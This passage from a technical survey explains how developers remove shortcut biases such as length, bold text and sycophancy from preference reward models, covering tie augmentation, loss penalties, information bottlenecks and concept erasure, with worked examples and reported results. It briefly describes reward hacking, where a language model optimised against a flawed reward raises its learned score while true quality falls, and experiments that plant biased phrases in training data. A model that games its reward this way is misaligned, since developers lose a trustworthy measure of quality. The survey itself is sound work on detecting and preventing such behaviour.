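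They also tried other sources of ties, such as paraphrasing an answer or rewriting the rejected answer so that its content matches the chosen one. Adding any of these kinds of ties worked better than training on the quality edits alone. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while ties with matched content gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's ranking stays the same after changes that preserve meaning.

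A developer who already knows the shortcut can attack it by name. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither response had a given bias and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The chosen response still wins. They fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. (He and colleagues built their debiasing data in the same way.)

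After fine-tuning, the models' average disagreement with the human majority across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon but by only 3.4 for length, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The baseline was the same models before fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself, as it did in He and colleagues' experiments.

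Labeling a pair as a tie trains the model to move a feature's effect towards zero, whether that effect is positive or negative. If the response with the feature is always labeled the loser, training keeps lowering the effect after it reaches zero, which can teach the model to penalize the feature.

### Letting the current model choose the pairs

Some ties affect training much more than others, depending on the gap g between the two scores. The derivative of the tie loss with respect to g is ½ tanh(g/2), which is about 0.05 when the scores differ by 0.2 and 0.45 when they differ by 3. If the scores are already equal, the derivative is zero and training on the tie changes nothing.

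Moya and colleagues use this to choose a small number of ties from an existing pool. They train a model on the ordinary comparisons, compute the gap on every candidate tie, keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction, and train a new model on the comparisons plus those ties. A counterfactual test measures this same gap for a single pair, so a developer who has run the test on the candidate ties can already rank them. Moya and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, no other rule based only on the gaps gives a larger expected reduction in reliance on the shortcut. The proof applies to log-linear policies and assumes that the spurious differences within ties follow a suitable Gaussian distribution.

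They tested the rule on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determine the better hotel. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, merely correlate with quality during training, and the correlation reverses in the test. Each tie pairs a winning hotel with a copy that has another hotel's values in those seven fields. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones, and 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. In a second task, where emojis were the shortcut, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

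Another rule, which takes more computation, also estimates which way each tie would move the model, since some ties increase reliance on the shortcut. It did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. In all these experiments, the shortcuts were known and the edits were nearly perfect. The experiments included a small reward model on synthetic features, but no reward model built from a language model.

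Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses without giving them any label. Fixed rules strip Markdown, cut repetition, tone down confident phrases or shorten the chosen response. For maths and code, the rules must keep every number. At each training step, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions, and the original pair gets a weight of

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

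where s is the average change in the chosen response's lead, plus a penalty if the rejected response overtakes it. If removing the bold text cuts the lead from 0.9 to 0.4, then s is 0.5 and the pair counts half.

This is an automatic form of reweighting. A pair that the model ranks correctly because of bold text loses weight, while a pair whose chosen response is already plain keeps its weight. If the 80 agreeing pairs in the length example fell to a weight of 0.25, they would balance the 20 conflicting ones. Like other forms of reweighting, the method can't supply conflicting pairs where none exist. Because s is in raw points, the weights also depend on the scale of the scores, which varies between reward models.

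The clearest test is the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen reward model trained in the ordinary way was right 41.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. DynaCF raised this to 50.0%, so style no longer misleads the model more often than not, but the model still does no better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy hardly changed on the easy part, where the better response has the more elaborate style.

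When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the weights once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. Recomputing them at every step after a short warm-up raised it to 73.1%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned a shortcut, so the changes in its scores after the edits are mostly noise. The extra scoring added about 12% overhead to training.

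They also trained on the edited responses, labeling each one as still better than the rejected response. Accuracy fell as these pairs were given more weight, down to 71.8% at the highest weight they tried. One explanation is that some of the labels were wrong.

### How augmentation fails

Editing a response can make its preference label wrong. Shortening an answer may remove the caveat that made it correct, and adding jargon may make a vague answer more precise. Borrowing responses from other prompts can also produce wrong labels, particularly in safety data. A polite refusal written for one harmful request is usually a good response to another, but RRM labels it worse than the new prompt's own responses, including the rejected one, which may contain the harmful instructions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable, and that assumption is weakest for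 safety data. RRM still improved safety accuracy overall, but the wrong labels may be one reason Crome does much better on safety. Crome never pairs a borrowed response with one of the prompt's own.

Filtering makes wrong labels more common among the pairs that remain. RRM and Crome both favour new pairs for which an existing reward model's prediction contradicts the label or has low confidence, and these pairs are the most likely to be mislabelled. Suppose 5% of new labels are wrong, and the filter keeps 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Wrong labels then make up 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19) = 19% of what remains. Choosing ties by their gap carries the same risk, because a botched edit produces a large gap. Developers should therefore have people relabel a sample of the remaining pairs without seeing the assigned labels. After training, wrong labels may reduce accuracy on questions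 with known answers. They might explain RRM's fall in reasoning performance, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts affected maths and code less to begin with, and reasoning improved in Srivastava and colleagues' replication on other data.

Rewritten text also carries the rewriter's style. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs, GPT-4o's rewrite is always the rejected response, so a reward model can lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's phrasing and may learn little about vagueness. Crome's rewrites are preferred when they improve an answer and rejected when they worsen it, which should reduce this problem. RRM and DynaCF avoid the problem because neither uses a language model to rewrite responses. To test for it, a developer can have the rewriter rephrase some ordinary responses without adding the bias, then score the originals and the rephrased versions before and after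 the repair. If the rephrased versions' scores fall relative to the originals', the reward model has learned to penalise the rewriter's style.

Finally, the correction can overshoot. After Bharadwaj and colleagues' fine-tuning, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers somewhat less often, so the new pairs left both preferences below the human rate. With 100 pairs per feature, these changes could be partly due to chance, but one-sided pairs would be expected to cause overshooting. It may not take many such pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' planted-bias experiment, 0.7% of the training data was enough to create a strong preference for bold text, and a similar share could presumably create a strong aversion.

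If the correction overshoots, the counterfactual test will show an effect that has changed sign, or a preference rate below that of human readers. The safest procedure is to add the new pairs in small batches, repeat the test after each batch, and stop when the effect reaches its target. The target for padding is zero on every kind of prompt. For lists, it may be zero on essays but well above zero on how-to guides, so the developer can't use a single pooled estimate to decide when to stop.

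## Removing a shortcut by changing the training objective

A developer who can't fix the data can keep it as it is and add a term to the loss that makes reliance on the shortcut costly. Most methods of this kind share one form:

loss = prediction loss + λ × D(score or representation, shortcut)

D measures the statistical dependence between its two arguments and equals zero when they are independent. The weight λ sets how much prediction accuracy the developer will give up for independence. If λ is too large, the solution with the lowest loss is to give every input the same score, which is independent of every feature but useless for prediction.

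Applying D to the score constrains only the output. Applying it to the activations aims to remove the shortcut from everything the head could read, which is more ambitious and harder to measure. (One variant replaces D with a classifier that learns to predict the shortcut from the activations. The next section covers it.)

### A kernel measure on four scores

The simplest choice for D is a correlation, but a correlation detects only linear relationships. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. Let a and a′ be scores of answers with a list, and b and b′ scores of answers without one. Then

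MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

The kernel k measures how similar two scores are. With k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), equal scores have a similarity of 1, scores one point apart have 0.61, and scores two points apart have 0.14.

For example, three scorers each score a formal answer and a chatty answer, both with and without a list. For scorer A, the average similarity within each group, including each score's similarity to itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.61 + 0.61)/4 = 0.803. The average between groups is 0.587, so MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.43.

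| Scorer | With list (formal, chatty) | Without list (formal, chatty) | Gap in averages | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| B | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a list changes each of these scores by one point. A correlation penalty would detect only scorer A. MMD also detects B, because B's scores spread out when lists are present. Neither detects C, whose two groups contain the same scores in a different order. A penalty that compares score distributions therefore can't replace a test with counterfactual pairs.

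For a continuous attribute such as length, a related measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks whether answers with similar lengths also tend to have similar scores.

### Which kind of independence

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that how the data arose determines whether the score should be independent of the shortcut overall or only among examples with the same label.

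If the label determines the text, as when a developer asks testers to write harmful requests, the score of a classifier that ignores the shortcut will be independent of the shortcut given the label. In preference data, an annotator judges existing text, so the score should be independent of the shortcut without conditioning on the label, provided that the examples weren't selected based on both the label and the shortcut. If such selection created the association between the label and the shortcut, the score should be independent of the shortcut given the label, as long as the association is purely spurious.

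The wrong penalty can push a classifier away from correct predictions. Suppose testers write 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and 80 of the harmful ones but only 20 of the harmless ones are rude. A perfect classifier flags 80% of the rude requests and 20% of the polite ones. A penalty on overall dependence between flagging and rudeness is therefore large, even though the classifier ignores rudeness. A penalty on dependence within each label is zero, because the classifier flags every harmful request and no harmless one, whether rude or polite.

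To satisfy the overall penalty, the classifier would have to flag the same share of rude and polite requests, which would limit its accuracy to at most 70%. It might flag half of each group, missing 30 rude harmful requests and flagging 30 polite harmless ones. It would also have to detect rudeness to treat the two groups differently, so the penalty would create the dependence on rudeness that it was meant to remove.

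Penalizing a reward model when its score depends on length within each label can push it away from scoring correctness if raters favor long answers. Suppose raters see 100 long and 100 short answers, half of each correct, and approve every correct answer plus half of the wrong long ones. An ideal score, which tracks only correctness, is independent of length overall. Among approved answers, however, all the short ones are correct but only two-thirds of the long ones are, so the penalty would count against the ideal score.

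Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a small language model, using Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they changed the spelling of common words such as "the" so that it correlated with the star rating. The penalty within each label is the right one here because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. With that penalty, changing the spelling flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the overall penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. In a second experiment, with natural text, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than with no penalty.

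Even the right penalty can remove useful information. The theory assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the shortcut is statistically independent of it. If capable models write answers that are both longer and more accurate, length and accuracy share a cause, and making the score independent of length will discard some information about accuracy. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too conservative in such cases.

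### A second head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads on the same activations, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict the preference. The loss is

ranking loss on (Q + L) + |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length) + |w_Q · w_L|

The correlation terms train the second head's output to correlate with length and the first head's output not to, and the last term keeps the heads' weight vectors at right angles. After training, the developer discards the second head. The only extra label is a token count, which requires no human annotation.

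Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on about 22,000 comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to almost zero, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Both GPT-4 and eight student raters also judged that language models trained against the quality head did better at similar response lengths.

The accuracy on subgroups is less encouraging:

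| Reward model | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model chose the longer response in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. It is unclear how the correlation can be zero when ODIN still chose the longer response more often than the annotators did.

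One likely reason is that ODIN computes the correlation across prompts, separately for chosen and rejected responses, so it never compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that score 0.5 and 1.5, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words that score 0 and 1. The longer response wins both comparisons by a full point, but the correlation across all four responses is zero. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this pattern because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. A developer could prevent this by penalising the correlation between the score gap and the length gap within pairs, with the order of the two responses randomised.

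### Several shortcuts at once

PRISM extends the approach to a list of shortcuts. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure length and vocabulary diversity with simple rules, and have GPT-4o rate other attributes, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. Their loss is

−log σ(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂ × sum of squared correlations between the score and each attribute

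K is a weighted average of kernels that compare the attributes of the two responses. It is near 1 when the responses match on every attribute and near 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it means that matched pairs need a slightly larger score gap to reach the same loss, so they have more influence on training. The effect is small. With λ₁ at 0.1, the largest value Ye and colleagues use, the gradient from a matched pair with a gap of one point increases by about 7%. The correlation term is the direct penalty on dependence.

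An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 87.0 for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, a Llama 3.1 version averaged 71.0, just above a Skywork model's 70.1. The Llama 3.1 version's rewards had close to zero correlation with length, tone and sycophancy on that benchmark.

But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the plainer response is better, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% on the easy part. Several baselines did better on the hard part, including one at 53.0%. As with ODIN, the correlation across responses is near zero, but the bias within pairs is strong. The remaining bias may also come from aspects of style that the attributes don't cover.

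Each attribute also has to be worth removing. The attributes that Ye and colleagues extracted include creativity and helpfulness. If the penalty covers helpfulness, it discourages the reward model from measuring what it is supposed to measure. If GPT-4o's ratings miss subtle flattery, the penalty leaves that flattery in place.

### Compressing the representation without naming a shortcut

An information bottleneck needs no list of attributes. In *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the network converts each response into a short, noisy code, and the reward depends only on that code. The loss is

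ranking loss + β × [KL(code of chosen response) + KL(code of rejected response)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code's distribution and standard Gaussian noise. An entry with mean μ and standard deviation s adds ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) to it. Pure noise adds nothing, while an entry that transmits a value of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.8. The network should therefore keep only information that lowers the ranking loss enough to offset the added penalty.

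An information bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the labels, but a shortcut does help. In the 100-pair example, length agrees with the label 80% of the time and provides 0.28 bits of information about it. A quality measure that is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits. If both take the same number of bits to encode and the code has room for only one, the bottleneck keeps length.

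The bottleneck should work better against noise. Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment, flipped 25% of its labels, and trained smaller reward models on them. When they optimised a language model against an ordinary reward model, the true score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising, whereas both kept rising with InfoRM. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later added a penalty during reinforcement learning for responses whose codes lie far from those of ordinary responses, because reward-hacked responses tended to have outlying codes.

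CausalRM splits the code in two. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, call the parts causal (c) and non-causal (n), and only c feeds the reward head. The loss is

ranking loss on c + KL costs for c and n + reconstruction error − adversary's loss on n

with a weight on each added term. The reconstruction term requires c and n together to preserve the original activation. The adversary is an extra head that learns to predict the preference from n, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. No attribute labels are necessary.

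However, the objective has no way to recognise a cause. In training data where longer answers usually win, length predicts the preference, so the adversarial term pushes length out of n and into c, where the reward head can read it. The experiments are more favourable than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared equally often on both sides. They also used reward models trained on ordinary maths data for reinforcement learning:

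| Reward model | Dialogue accuracy lost because of the phrase | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.4 points | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 8.9 points | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 4.0 points | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 1.7 points | 74.0% |

GoalRM learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected responses. Although the added phrase was highly predictive, both bottleneck methods relied on it less than the ordinary model did. Perhaps the noise in the code limits how much any one feature can dominate the reward. Yang and colleagues do not establish why, and their test was narrow because it used only one artificial phrase.

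The language model scored 66.9% on maths before training, and training it against InfoRM made it much worse, even though InfoRM's accuracy on comparisons was only 1.8 points below the ordinary reward model's. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned InfoRM as carefully as their own method. Still, InfoRM's resistance to a planted shortcut evidently didn't guarantee resistance to whatever the language model found during training.

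### When the intended features are identifiable

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when anyone could recover the intended features from data at all. Their method, CARD, first trains an autoencoder with the loss

reconstruction error + β × KL(code, prior given S) + λ × HSIC(C, S)

S is a measured proxy for the shortcut, such as length or the presence of a phrase, and C is the part of the code that should be independent of S. A small reward model then learns preferences from C alone.

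Ng and colleagues prove that C can recover all the latent features that are independent of S, up to an invertible transformation, if the features tied to the shortcut vary enough with S and the autoencoder matches the data distribution. CausalRM lacks this guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only features independent of S. If thorough answers are longer, thoroughness depends on length, and C may not retain it.

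They also prove a version without S, which relies on differences between annotators. Each annotator's reward must be a linear function of some of the latent features. Every annotator must use all the intended features, and no spurious feature may influence all of them. Because of the last condition, the result doesn't cover the most worrying cases, where all annotators share a preference for length or flattery that would look exactly like an intended feature.

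The text experiments measured S directly and used BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." was correlated with correct answers during training. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across test data in which these correlations varied. CRM is an ordinary reward model with an added invariance penalty.

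| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD's advantage is large, but its worst-case accuracy of 60% is not far above guessing. Much of the advantage may come from the autoencoder itself. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that used the autoencoder's whole code, including the part tied to the shortcut, reached 55%. Separating that part from the rest added only 5 points, though it reduced a direct measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

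### Objectives that use groups or environments

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) doesn't measure dependence. It divides the training data into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over scorers: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

For length, the groups could be the 80 pairs where the longer response wins and the 20 where the shorter one wins. If a scorer uses only length, ordinary training gives it a weight of 1.39, and the groups' losses are 0.22 and 1.61. At a weight of zero, both losses are 0.69. Any positive weight raises the second group's loss and any negative weight raises the first's, so zero minimizes the worst group's loss. Rebalancing gives the same answer here, but Group DRO adjusts the groups' influence during training as their losses change.

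Group DRO, like reweighting, can fail when a large network memorises its training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, found that Group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA under standard settings, with a worst-group accuracy of about 41% for both. With a strong penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached about 87%. Mislabelled data can also cause problems, because a group with many wrong labels keeps a high loss and the method concentrates on fitting its errors.

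Group DRO needs to know the shortcut for each training example. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), needs only a label for each example's source, or environment. It looks for a representation on which the same final head is optimal in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to each environment's loss:

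loss = sum over environments of [lossₑ + λ × (slope of lossₑ)²]

The slope is how fast the loss would change if the developer multiplied every score by a number slightly different from 1. It is zero when the head's scale is already optimal for that environment.

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of pairs from one source and 60% from another. The best weight for length is 1.39 in the first and 0.41 in the second, so no single weight suits both. A quality measure that is right 75% of the time in both sources has a best weight of 1.10 in each. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore favours quality, without anyone having to identify length as a shortcut. If length had won 80% of pairs in both sources, its best weight would also have been the same in both, and IRM would not have rejected it.

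Changes in how well two shortcuts predict the winner can also cancel across environments. Suppose bold text wins 60% of pairs in the first source and 80% in the second, and is independent of length given the winner. A scorer that adds one point for greater length and one for bold text then has the same best weight, 0.90, in both sources. It satisfies IRM's condition while relying on two shortcuts, and combining it with the quality measure gives a lower training loss than using quality alone. The scorer would fail the condition if training included a third source where neither feature predicts the winner.

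*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail unless there are more environments than spurious features. This condition is hard to meet for a reward model, which may have dozens of shortcuts, because a typical preference dataset has only a handful of sources to use as environments. For nonlinear models, the paper constructs a scorer that almost satisfies the IRM penalty on the training environments but behaves like an ordinary, shortcut-using model on sufficiently different data.

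### Small batches and large vectors

Training computes a dependence penalty on one small batch at a time, which works tolerably for a single score but badly for a large activation vector. The error is easy to calculate with the kernel k(u, v) = u · v, because MMD² is then the squared distance between the two group averages. Suppose a batch has 16 long and 16 short answers, and every coordinate varies independently with variance 1 and has no relation to length. Ideally the expected squared distance would be zero, but chance differences raise it to 2 × (number of coordinates)/16.

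Chance differences between the two groups add an average of 0.125 to the penalty for a single score. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, they add 512, with random variation of about 11 from batch to batch. A real length effect of one unit along one direction would add only 1. Subtracting the expected 512 leaves the random variation, so the effect is still too small to detect in any one batch. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Applying the penalty within each label increases the noise because it splits the batch into four groups instead of two.

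The errors partly average out over many batches, but a noisy penalty slows training, and a large λ amplifies the noise. Penalising only the score is more reliable, though Chen and colleagues note that even with a single score, perfect decorrelation is hard to achieve on small batches. Developers can also use larger batches or estimate the group averages over many recent batches.

### Ordinary weight penalties

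Most training already includes a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay or, in linear regression, ridge regularisation. It can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. Suppose the label equals a core feature with variance 1, and a shortcut has variance 4 and a correlation of 0.8 with the core feature. The table shows how far the fitted prediction moves when each feature changes by one standard deviation:

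| Strength of weight penalty | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Without a penalty on the size of the weights, regression does not use the shortcut. With a moderate penalty, it relies mainly on the shortcut, because the shortcut varies more than the intended feature and can change the prediction by the same amount with a smaller weight. A very strong penalty suppresses both features.

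The penalty helps when the shortcut varies little. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated and equally predictive, with effects of 0.50 each, but the shortcut's standard deviation is a tenth of the core feature's. A penalty of 0.1 then lowers the core feature's effect only to 0.45 but the shortcut's to 0.05.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) derives how much a ridge regression with many features relies on a spurious one, based on the covariance of the data and the strength of the penalty. It also proves that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss on ordinary data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases that reliance. A developer who tunes weight decay on ordinary held-out data will therefore get a model that relies more on the shortcut than one trained with a slightly weaker penalty.

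Their analysis of the random features model, a simple wide network, shows that it behaves like a regularised linear regression, so a similar effect can arise without an explicit penalty. Neither result covers a fine-tuned language model. But weight decay is easy to vary, and a developer can choose it by worst-group accuracy or by the shortcut's effect on counterfactual pairs instead of by ordinary test loss.

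## Removing a shortcut from a trained model's representation

Changing the data or the objective requires retraining the scorer, which is expensive and may be impossible for a developer who uses someone else's reward model. The alternative is to edit the trained network's activations so that the shortcut no longer affects the score. Most of these edits are forms of concept erasure, which changes a representation so that a given class of predictors can no longer predict a concept from it. The methods differ in which class of predictors they work against. If the edit comes just before a linear head, however, it only has to work against that head.

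### Projecting out one direction

Null-space projection subtracts from an activation h its component along a unit direction p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The strength α is normally 1, which removes the whole component. If the edit comes just before a linear head with weights w, the new score is

w·h′ + b = w·h − α(w·p)(p·h) + b = [w − α(w·p)p]·h + b

The projection therefore gives the same scores as leaving the activations unchanged and replacing w with w − α(w·p)p. At full strength, this removes p's term from the split of the score described earlier. A developer can edit w, a vector of a few thousand numbers, once and then run the reward model as usual.

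If p is the difference-of-means direction from a set of matched pairs, then δ = |δ|p, and the edit reduces the average score gap on those pairs to w·δ − (w·p)(p·δ) = 0, although a new probe could still find the feature in h′. On other texts, the edit works only to the extent that the feature moves their activations along p.

Projecting out the weights of a linear probe does not guarantee this. Take the earlier example with two coordinates. Long answers average 0.5 and short ones −0.5 on the first coordinate, and both average 0 on the second. Within each group, the coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the head adds the two coordinates, so that length is worth one point:

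| Edit | Activation after the edit | Points for length | Mean squared change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0 |
| Project out difference of means | (0, x₂) | 0 | 1.25 |
| Project out best probe | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Project out a second probe too | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.85 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0 | 0.61 |

The best probe detects length very well, but removing its direction leaves 88% of the effect on the score.

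### Defeating every linear predictor

*Null It Out* (2020) removes the leftover information with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps on what remains until new classifiers do little better than chance. In the example, long and short answers still differ by 0.62 along the one direction that survives the first projection. A second classifier finds this difference, and projecting it out leaves nothing of the representation, although one well-chosen projection would have been enough to remove the difference between long and short answers.

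The same waste occurs on real data. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared INLP with a single projection along the difference of means to remove gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the best projection directly by setting up a game:

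min over predictors θ, max over projections P: total loss of θ when it predicts the concept from Ph

The projection P may remove at most k directions. For linear regression, the exact solution is to remove the covariance between the activations and the concept, which for a yes-or-no concept points along the difference of means. For classification, R-LACE approximates the solution. The set of projections is hard to optimise over because an average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE also allows these averages during training. It alternates gradient steps for the predictor and for P, returning P to the allowed set each time. The result depends on how well the optimisation works, and the developer has to choose k.

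*LEACE* (2023) removes both limitations with a formula. It proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any non-negative convex loss.
- The mean activation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.

If all groups have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under a convex loss. Convexity makes a predictor's average loss on a group at least as large as the loss at its average prediction for that group. A linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the group's mean activation, so equal means give every group the same average prediction. Always outputting that value would therefore do at least as well.

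Many edits equalise the means. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and μ is the overall mean. For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − [q·(h − μ)]δ, where q = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

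Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and q points along the weights of the best least-squares probe. LEACE thus uses the probe to determine how much to subtract along the difference of means. In the example, it replaces the first coordinate with 0.8x₂, the value predicted from the second, rather than with zero.

Of all linear edits that equalise the means, LEACE changes a linear head's scores least, because the proof also covers a measure of distance that counts only changes in the head's output. In the example, the mean squared change in score is 0.61, about half that of the ordinary projection. This edit is also equivalent to giving the head new weights, w − (w·δ)q, and a new constant.

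The guarantee covers only average loss, so rankings can still reveal the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two groups have equal means, a linear score can still be informative under AUC, which measures how well a score ranks pairs. Suppose that after the edit every short answer scores 0, three-quarters of long answers score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a random long answer scores higher than a random short one 75% of the time. Reward models are mostly used to rank responses, so a developer should check the win rate after erasure as well as the average effect. The guarantee also holds only for the whole distribution, so long answers could still score higher on essays if they scored lower on maths problems.

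LEACE does not use the labels that the scorer is supposed to predict. A successor, SPLINCE, also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains. This protects useful information that lies in the same direction as the concept, but the task labels may also contain the shortcut, as preference labels do.

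### Nonlinear predictors

A nonlinear predictor can tell two groups of activations apart even when their means are equal. Suppose the activations of long answers lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and those of short ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every long answer and −1 for every short one.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies R-LACE in a larger space that can include products of activations, where a linear predictor corresponds to a nonlinear one on the original activations. The edit protects against predictors that use the same kernel, but not against other nonlinear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies a version of LEACE, then learns a projection that makes the distributions of activations with and without the concept match, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Removing more dimensions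 erases the concept more thoroughly but also loses more of the other information.

Adversarial training has the weakest guarantee. It trains the network together with a classifier, the adversary, that tries to predict the shortcut from the activations:

- the adversary minimises its own loss
- the rest of the network minimises preference loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary's gradient changes sign when it enters the network, so each update makes the shortcut harder for the current adversary to detect. The adversary can be a deep network, so in principle the method can remove nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves. But the network only has to make the current adversary fail. For example, it could reverse the direction that represents length, which would make the adversary wrong almost every time without removing any information. A new classifier trained afterwards on the frozen activations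 may still find the shortcut. The method also requires retraining, unlike the others here.

A linear head can't use the product of two coordinates, so nonlinear erasure has no advantage over linear erasure just before the head. It matters in earlier layers, because later layers could compute the product and pass it to the head. *LEACE* offers a linear alternative called concept scrubbing, which applies its erasure formula at every layer in turn.

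### Length, hedging and position in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* applied null-space projection to the last activation of its five reward models. For length, the researchers computed the difference of means between verbose and concise correct answers to maths problems. The table shows how often the verbose correct answer beat the incorrect one, and the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, before and after the projection:

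| Reward model | Verbose answer wins, before | After | Length correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.267 | 0.305 |

In DeBERTa, the older model, the correlation almost disappeared. Without length to rely on, the model did slightly worse than guessing. For the four newer models, removing the penalty on verbose answers raised accuracy on those answers and changed accuracy on concise ones by less than a point.

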